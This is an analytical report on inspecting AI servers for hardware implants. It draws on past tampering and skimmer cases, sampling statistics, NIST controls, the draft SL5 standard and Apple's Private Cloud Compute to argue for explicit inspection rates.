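On September 17, 2024, thousands of pagers belonging to members of the Lebanese group Hezbollah exploded. Israel had built explosives into them. Reuters reported the following month that the group had bought about 5,000 pagers and had put some through airport security scanners when they arrived, without finding anything suspicious. The explosive was a thin sheet of about six grams between two battery cells, and its detonator had no metal parts visible on an X-ray. Hezbollah also noticed that the batteries drained faster than expected but did not treat this as a serious warning.

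If every pager in the delivery was altered, the number checked hardly mattered. Scanning all 5,000 would have missed the tampering, but taking apart one battery might have revealed it.

US experts who take grid equipment apart to look for security problems reportedly found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese-made solar inverters, which connect solar panels to the power grid. Reuters reported the finding in May 2025, citing two people. One of them said the experts had also found cellular radios in batteries from several Chinese suppliers. Reuters could not determine how many units the experts had examined, so the share of affected units is unknown. The finding also does not establish hostile intent, because a manufacturer may reuse a standard module that contains a radio and leave the radio out of the manual.

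The best-known hidden devices in AI servers are location trackers placed by the US government. Reuters reported in August 2025 that officials had secretly put them in some shipments of AI chips to detect smuggling to China. A 2024 shipment of Dell servers with Nvidia chips had large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones in the packaging and inside the servers. One source had seen pictures and videos of resellers removing trackers from Dell and Supermicro servers.

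These resellers had a reason to suspect a tracker and knew roughly what one looked like. A tracker also needs a power source and a way to report its position, so it is probably easier to find than a chip that taps a wire and stays inactive. Still, the case shows that someone can put a foreign device into a current AI server during shipping, and that a motivated buyer can sometimes find it. Smugglers can fool inspectors too, as the 2026 indictment over replica servers with copied serial numbers illustrates.

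### Card skimmers in fuel pumps

The only large body of figures comes from card skimming at fuel pumps. A skimmer is a device that copies payment cards, and criminals often hide one inside a pump by clipping it to the cable behind the card reader, which can take less than ten seconds. Like a hardware implant in a server, this kind of skimmer is a small foreign part among legitimate wiring, and an inspector has to open the machine to see it.

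*Please Pay Inside* (Bhaskar, Bland and colleagues, 2019) reports that Arizona's inspectors looked for card skimmers during 7,325 visits to gas stations between 2016 and 2018 and found them on 1.5% of the visits. The researchers also tested a quicker method, a phone app that detects skimmers by their Bluetooth signal. Many skimmers use Bluetooth so that criminals can collect the card data from a car. Volunteers and inspectors in six states scanned 1,185 stations with the app and found 64 skimmers at 34 of them. Officials recovered 33 of the skimmers only because the app had prompted them to look.

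A hand search of a station takes about half an hour. The app typically detected a skimmer within three seconds of coming near the station. Over seven months in Arizona, inspectors running the app recovered 42 skimmers, of which the app had detected 36, a sensitivity of 86%. In 45 of 757 inspections, the app flagged a device but the inspector found no skimmer.

Both figures assume that the hand searches were correct, but inspectors sometimes missed skimmers. At one station, the app flagged four devices that inspectors failed to find, and a more experienced team found all four in a second search. Some of the 45 apparent false alarms may therefore have been real skimmers, and the 86% leaves out any skimmers that both the app and the inspector missed.

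Bhaskar and colleagues also rechecked old scans once they knew better what to look for. They found two skimmers that the app had first recorded six months earlier and that were still running. A server buyer should keep all its inspection photographs and X-rays, because inspectors who learn of a new type of implant might find others like it in images they have already cleared.

The US Secret Service now sweeps stores, cash machines and fuel pumps for card skimmers. Money Laundering News' *Inside the Secret Service's Nationwide Crackdown on Card Skimming* (2026) reports that the sweeps found 411 skimmers in nearly 60,000 terminals in 2025, or about one in 146. Results vary by place. In June 2026, agents removed 35 skimmers from 3,935 terminals in New York City, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Secret Service escalates war on credit card skimmers* (2026). The HHS Office of Inspector General's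 *U.S. Secret Service-Led Outreach Operation Nets Five Illegal Skimming Devices* (2026) reports that a sweep of more than 3,000 terminals in northern California in April 2026 found five.

In Seattle in October 2026, agents checked more than 800 card terminals and found no skimmers, according to KIRO 7's *Secret Service operation targets EBT card skimming fraud in Seattle* (2026). The Secret Service still considered the operation a success. If the terminals were a random sample and the agents missed nothing, we can be 95% confident that no more than about 0.4% of terminals in the area had skimmers.

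Finding skimmers does little to deter the people who plant them if they risk losing only the device. The parts cost $20 or less, and Bhaskar and colleagues estimate that one skimmer brings in at least $4,253 a day.

### How the finds and misses came about

The table puts the cases side by side. "Unknown" means that no public figure exists.

| Case | Units at risk | Tampered units | Share inspected | Method | What led to discovery |
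|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow typewriters, 1978 | About 250, if as many as in 1984 | 4 | Unknown | X-ray of the motor and power parts | Missed |
| Moscow typewriters, 1984 | About 250 | 13, plus 3 in Leningrad | 44 at home, the rest on site | Visual check and X-ray | Tip from an ally |
| NSA interceptions | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No known find by a buyer | Leaked document |
| Supermicro boards (disputed) | About 2,000 servers at Apple, by its own count | None confirmed | Sample of unstated size | Examination and functional tests | Press reports, no specimen |
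| Counterfeit switches, 2019 | Unknown | At least 2 | 2 taken apart | Comparison with a genuine switch | Failure after an upgrade |
| Aksoy's network devices | Unknown | Tens of thousands | Unknown | Customs checks and a criminal investigation | About 180 seizures, among other evidence |
| Lebanon pagers, 2024 | About 5,000 | Thousands | Unknown | Airport scanners | Missed until they exploded |
| Inverters, 2025 | Unknown | "Some" | Unknown | Teardown | Security examination |
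| Trackers in AI servers | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Search by resellers | Apparently suspicion |
| Arizona fuel stations, 2016–2018 | 7,325 station visits | Skimmers on 1.5% of visits | All visits counted | Search by hand | Mostly routine inspection |
| Fuel stations in six states | 1,185 stations | 64 skimmers at 34 stations | All scanned | Bluetooth scan, then search by hand | The scan alone for 33 skimmers |
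| Secret Service sweeps, 2025 | Nearly 60,000 terminals | 411 | All those counted | Inspection of terminals | Planned sweeps |

No confirmed find in the table came from a documented random sample. In the typewriter and 2019 switch cases, a tip or a malfunction came before the successful inspection. Routine checks led to many of the skimmer finds and perhaps the inverter find, but the inspectors did not choose the stations and equipment at random.

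Routine checks find skimmers largely because skimmers are common. If 1.5% of stations have one, inspecting about 200 stations gives a 95% chance of finding at least one skimmer, even if those 200 are a tiny share of all stations. Sampling a similarly small share of a large server fleet is much less likely to find a single tampered server, so the skimmer figures support sampling to detect mass compromise but not targeted implantation.

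Where the reason is known, inspections usually missed tampering because the test was weak. The 1978 X-rays covered the wrong part, the airport scanners could not recognize the explosive, and the first team at the fuel station did not search thoroughly enough. Aksoy's trade is the clearest case of too little coverage. Customs stopped many shipments, but tens of thousands of devices still reached the United States.

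A buyer should be cautious about concluding that the choice of test matters more than the number of units inspected, because a sample that is too small is harder to discover afterward than a weak test. A weak test leaves a record that someone can later recognize as a mistake. If an inspector opens 100 servers and the implant is in another one, the record contains 100 correct results, and people may never learn that the sample was too small.

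The typewriter case also shows that finding one implant makes it easier to find more. Ten of the 16 bugs turned up only after the NSA had taught others what to look for. A buyer that finds one implant should therefore expect to repeat earlier inspections with a better test, including on machines that passed.

### The cases nobody knows about

These cases are a biased sample of hardware tampering, because they leave out implants that nobody has discovered and those that governments and companies have found but kept secret. The NSA at first briefed officials on GUNMAN one at a time in a soundproof room, and the public heard of it only after a leak to CBS in March 1985. A company that finds an implant may also stay silent, for instance to watch the attacker.

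Documented cases make inspection look better than it is, because tampering that nobody discovers is not recorded. Suppose attackers plant 50 crude implants, of which 80% are eventually found, and 50 well-hidden ones, of which 4% are. The public record would then contain 40 crude implants and two well-hidden ones, so a reader would think that about 95% of implants are crude, when the real share is half.

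The same bias affects how implants seem to be discovered. Malfunctions will be overrepresented because an implant that breaks its host machine is more likely to become known than one that doesn't. The public record would also understate the value of sampling if intelligence agencies regularly find implants through random checks and keep the finds secret.

For these reasons, nobody can use the table to estimate how often attackers tamper with AI servers or what share of implants an inspection would find. The cases are better evidence of what is possible. For example, one implant went undetected for eight years in a building where people expected to be spied on.

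The skimmer surveys are less affected because they also count the clean stations and terminals. Deliberate tests avoid part of the problem too. In the Cloudborne experiment, the researchers made the change themselves, so they knew exactly what the cleaning process had missed.

AI companies could produce similar figures by pooling their inspection results, including the clean ones. If ten companies each opened 300 randomly chosen servers and found nothing, they could together rule out a tampering rate above 0.1% across their combined fleets with 95% confidence, assuming the fleets are similar in size and the inspections detect any tampering present in the servers opened. Each company alone could rule out only a rate above 1% in its own fleet.

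## What security standards and operators require today

US federal agencies already have to plan inspections for hardware tampering, and AI companies can adopt the same rules. These rules are far less specific than the sampling formulas, so an organization can comply whether it opens three servers a year or every server.

### NIST's inspection rule

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53) is a catalog of security measures. Under its control SR-10, on inspection for tampering, an organization specifies which systems or components it will inspect and chooses one or more of three occasions: at random, at a set frequency, or when something suggests that an inspection is needed. SR-10 doesn't include a sample size, so an organization that chooses random inspection doesn't have to state a rate.

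NIST's examples of what should prompt an inspection include changes in packaging, specifications, factory location or seller. Such changes would be common in AI hardware, because makers keep adding factories and revising their boards. A buyer who inspected after every one might have to inspect most deliveries. NIST also explains that the control is for equipment that has left areas the organization controls, which includes a server coming back from repair.

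Two neighboring controls in the catalog are relevant, though neither includes a number. SR-5(2) calls for assessing a system before accepting it, and lists visual inspection, X-rays and attempted break-ins among the possible methods. SR-11(2) calls for tracking the configuration of parts awaiting repair or return to service, which supports the quarantine shelf described earlier.

myctrl.tools' *SR-10 Inspection Of Systems Or Components* lists SR-10 in NIST's baselines for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems, so even an agency's least sensitive systems start with it. For cloud services that handle US defense data, myctrl.tools' *SR-10 Inspection of Systems or Components* lists no specific values at any level, including the level for secret information.

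NIST's *Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management Practices for Systems and Organizations* (2022), or SP 800-161, goes further and recommends that organizations inspect at least their critical systems and components, both before use and periodically afterwards. Organizations should write inspection into their contracts with suppliers and integrators, who should pass the requirement on to their own subcontractors. Organizations decide what is critical through a criticality analysis, giving special attention to components that several systems share. A management module (BMC) used in every server of a cluster would probably count as critical.

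The guide also recommends some of the measures against targeting discussed earlier. An organization can vary its delivery companies, routes and resupply times at random, send critical components to a trusted depot that conceals the final user, and ship hardware separately from the information about it. NIST warns that attackers can exploit the predictability that makes supply chains efficient. They could also exploit a fixed inspection pattern, such as checking every tenth crate.

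The catalog leaves out the numbers for good reasons. It applies to both office laptops and military networks, and an attacker could use a published sampling rate to decide how many units to alter. But because each organization sets its own numbers, compliance is weak evidence of security. An auditor can check whether an organization followed its own rule, but may have no basis for objecting that the rule was too lenient.

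### The draft SL5 standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the only one of these standards written for frontier AI companies, and it is still a draft. Version 0.1, which came out in March 2026, sets out requirements for protecting AI models against the most capable states.

SL5 stands for Security Level 5, a term from the research organization RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. According to the SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, RAND identified 38 ways to attack an AI company and defined five security levels, for attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to top state operations. The task force, a nonprofit project that brings together AI companies, chip providers and security specialists, concluded that current best practice falls short of SL5.

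Thiergart and colleagues consider an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Those resources are more than enough to test implants against the usual inspections beforehand.

Two parts of the draft deal with checking hardware. Under SR-5(2), the organization assesses "a sample" of AI accelerators, meaning GPUs and similar chips, before accepting them. The purpose is to confirm that three security features work:

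- The accelerator keeps the host server from reading its protected memory.
- Attestation produces valid cryptographic proofs.
- The accelerator rejects firmware without a valid signature.

A small sample is reasonable for this purpose. A design flaw that lets the host read protected memory will be in every accelerator of that model, so testing one may reveal it. But an accelerator with an added component that taps a wire could pass all three tests, so this is a weak way to search for implants.

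That search comes under SR-10. Following SP 800-161, the draft requires physical inspection of critical hardware before first use and periodically afterward. It suggests X-rays, materials analysis and electrical tests, but sets no sample size, sensitivity or confidence level for either control.

The draft sets precise requirements in other areas. Companies must screen their staff again every 13 to 18 months, depending on how sensitive the job is. Links between sites need at least two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that one compromised supplier can't expose the traffic. Racks that process the most sensitive models need shielding that weakens radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. The shielding figure could have come from an existing government specification, but a figure for implant inspection had no such source.

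The draft partly compensates for this by making implants less useful. Servers that work directly with protected model weights belong in isolated networks called Weight Enclaves, where hardware limits how fast data can leave. Copying out a one-terabyte model would take about 93 days at 1 megabit per second, or two and a half years at a tenth of that speed, although compressing the weights first would shorten the theft. Thiergart and colleagues leave the limit to each company and note that it works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that legitimately have to leave.

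A limit like this also makes deterrence easier. Suppose it leaves a thief with a hidden implant only a 10% chance of getting the weights out. With a 3% sample, a perfect check and a single implant, the thief's loss if caught would have to be about 3.2 times the value of the weights to deter the theft, compared with 32 times without the limit. The limit does nothing against an implant meant for sabotage, which doesn't need to send anything out.

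Current hardware may not pass the draft's acceptance tests. On Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, memory protection depends on a secure area in the server's processor, whereas the draft calls for the accelerator to control that protection. Thiergart and colleagues add that commercial makers exclude physical attacks from the threats they design against. The researchers therefore want AI companies to negotiate with chipmakers while a chip is still in design, since nobody can add such protections later.

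Inspection before first use also needs early planning. The task force wants companies to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, but by then an existing cluster may have been running for years. Inspecting 10,000 installed servers at four staff-hours each would take 40,000 hours, which is six months of full-time work for about 39 inspectors. Anyone in the secure areas without an escort would need the highest of the draft's five staff clearances, so the company would have to vet most of those inspectors in advance.

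The contributors acknowledged in the draft include security officials from Anthropic and OpenAI and former security chiefs of Google DeepMind and Google Cloud. Being acknowledged doesn't mean that they endorse everything in the draft or that their companies have committed to any inspections. As described earlier, Google withholds credentials from machines with unapproved firmware. This check applies to every machine but is not a physical inspection.

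### NIST's draft on AI data centers

NIST has also begun writing guidance for AI data centers. The July 2026 draft by Guo and Tomlinson, SP 800-239, covers the computing environment, meaning how an operator manages access, computation and storage. It leaves the supply chain, staff, building and site perimeter to a related project. The public comment period closed on September 25, 2026.

The division is a practical problem for hardware inspection because a tampered management module is a supply chain problem when it arrives and a computing problem once it is running. The draft warns about threats to management modules but gives no guidance on how many of them a buyer should examine.

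Like the SL5 draft, SP 800-239 mentions limiting how fast data can enter and leave some high-security sites. Guo and Tomlinson describe their analysis as groundwork for later guidelines, so NIST still has time to add inspection rates, or at least a method for choosing them.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a working service in which every server is inspected. The service runs AI models for iPhone and Mac users when a request is too demanding for their own device. Apple built the original servers around its own chips.

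At the factory, Apple inventories each server's components and takes high-resolution images of them, then seals the server and activates a tamper switch. When the server reaches the data center, several Apple teams validate it again by comparing data from independent sources, while an outside observer monitors the process. If the server passes, Apple issues a certificate for cryptographic keys tied to that server's chip. A user's device will not send data to a server without a valid certificate.

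This sequence closes some of the gaps found in other inspection programs. Like the integrator photographs suggested earlier, the factory images give the later check a reference for that particular server. The certificate also makes inspection hard to skip or postpone, because a server can't go into service without one.

An Ernst & Young firm audited this process for Apple (2026), covering May 2025 to April 2026. Each server must pass five validation checks, and members of three separate Apple teams must take part whenever the company issues certificates. Since one session can cover thousands of servers, software performs most steps the same way each time. It can also repeat one check on one server, so someone else can easily verify the result. Requiring three teams makes it harder for a corrupt employee to certify a bad server, but it doesn't help if an implant looks normal to everyone.

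The auditor concluded that Apple's controls were effective enough to give reasonable assurance that it had met its commitments. This conclusion is evidence that Apple follows its procedure, but it doesn't measure how many implants the procedure would catch. The auditor's list of unavoidable limitations includes persistent attackers with advanced technical means, who are the main concern here.

The audit also does not cover the physical security of data centers that Apple rents from other companies. Apple expects those companies to keep camera recordings of entrances to server areas for 90 days. If an implant stayed silent for several months, like the NSA's in the case described earlier, the recording of the person who installed it could be deleted before the implant became active. Keeping recordings longer would cheaply improve the chance of identifying an attacker.

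Apple assumes that a sophisticated attacker might still get a few altered servers past these checks, so it tries to prevent anyone from steering a chosen user's requests to those servers. It calls this method target diffusion. An independent relay hides the user's internet address, and the request carries nothing that identifies the user to Apple's routing system. The user's device encrypts the request so that only a small group of servers can read it. Apple intends these measures to force an attacker who wants one person's data to attempt a broad compromise, which is more likely to be noticed.

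Target diffusion could make tampering much easier to find by random inspection. Suppose a service has 10,000 servers and assigns each request a random group of ten. An attacker would need to alter about 670 servers for a 50% chance of reading a particular request. By the sampling formula, opening 44 random servers would then give a 95% chance of finding an altered one, if the check is perfect. Without target diffusion, the attacker could alter one server and direct the request to it, and the same 44 inspections would have a 0.4% chance of finding it.

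Target diffusion protects users' data but not the model itself, because every server that answers requests needs access to the model.

Apple also has an advantage over most buyers of AI servers because it designs both the chips and the machines and can build its checks into the production line. Its recent expansion puts it closer to an ordinary buyer's position. Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* reports that the service is moving into Google Cloud and keeping its core security model. SoftwareSeni's *Private Cloud Compute and the Trust Infrastructure Behind Apple’s OS 27* reports that the expansion includes Nvidia GPUs and that attestation there relies on two independent vendors, so compromising one is not enough to defeat it. It also describes a permanent record of every hardware component, which Apple can add to but not delete from. Like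 a platform certificate, such a record would not reveal a replacement part with a copied serial number.

The table compares the inspection requirements.

| Rule or practice | What to inspect | When | How many units | Minimum sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SP 800-53, SR-10 | The organization decides | At random, at intervals or on suspicion | The organization decides | None |
| SP 800-161 | Critical systems and components, at least | Before use and periodically | Depends on what is critical | None |
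| SL5 draft, SR-5(2) | Security features of AI accelerators | Before acceptance | "A sample" | None |
| SL5 draft, SR-10 | Critical hardware | Before first use and periodically | Depends on what is critical | None |
| Private Cloud Compute | Servers and their components | At the factory and on arrival | Every server | Not stated |

### Applying the SL5 draft to 10,000 servers

An AI company that receives 10,000 eight-GPU servers and wants to follow the SL5 draft first has to decide which hardware is critical. If the cluster will train a protected model, most of its servers will work directly with the weights and belong in a Weight Enclave. The company could reasonably call all 10,000 servers critical, or only their 80,000 GPUs, or only the management modules and the encryption devices at the edge of the site.

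The company then needs to choose a sample of GPUs for the functional tests. Testing one GPU would meet the requirement as worded and might expose a flaw in the design. If the company is also worried that a security feature is faulty in 1% of the GPUs, it needs to test about 300 to have a 95% chance of including a faulty one.

The cost depends more on which physical inspection a company chooses. At one day per server, X-raying all 10,000 within 120 days would require 84 stations. The draft also lists electrical tests, which miss many implants and which the factory may already have done. Two companies could therefore both report that they had inspected all their critical hardware, although one had a far better chance of finding an implant.

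The wording is also unclear about whether a company may inspect a sample of its critical servers or must inspect every one. The table shows four choices for a visual comparison that costs $2,000 per server, assuming 80% sensitivity and independent misses.

| Servers opened | Cost | Chance of finding one tampered server | Chance if ten are tampered | Chance if 100 are tampered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
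| 10 | $20,000 | 0.1% | 0.8% | 8% |
| 368 | $736,000 | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 1,000 | $2 million | 8% | 57% | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | $20 million | 80% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

"Periodically" is just as open to interpretation. A company that opens each server once every five years, in random order, will take two and a half years on average to reach an implant that someone adds after delivery. Opening each one every year cuts the average to six months but costs five times as much. The company must also decide who draws the sample, how to resolve false alarms, and whether one confirmed implant is enough to refuse the whole delivery.

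NIST's supply chain guide describes a method that could supply the missing numbers. In one example, a fictional software company faces a 20% annual chance of losing $350 million through a flaw in a reused component, an expected loss of $70 million a year. The company will tolerate no more than $20 million, so it chooses measures that cut the chance to 5% and the expected loss to $17.5 million.

The server buyer can do the same calculation. If it estimates a 5% chance of an attack that would cost $1 billion, its expected loss is $50 million. Inspection has to stop 60% of attacks to bring this down to $20 million. Assuming that finding one implant in time leads the buyer to the others, it needs to open about 1,100 servers if the attacker would alter ten, or 7,500 if only one. These numbers depend on guesses about the attacker, but putting the guesses in writing lets other people challenge them.

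A buyer who settles on ten could complete the rule this way: "Before first use, inspect every management node and every server that stores model weights, plus 1,100 other servers drawn at random after delivery. Inspect a new random 5% each quarter, and any server that returns from repair or arrives with a damaged seal." An auditor could check whether the buyer had followed each step, which is impossible with a rule that asks only for "a sample".
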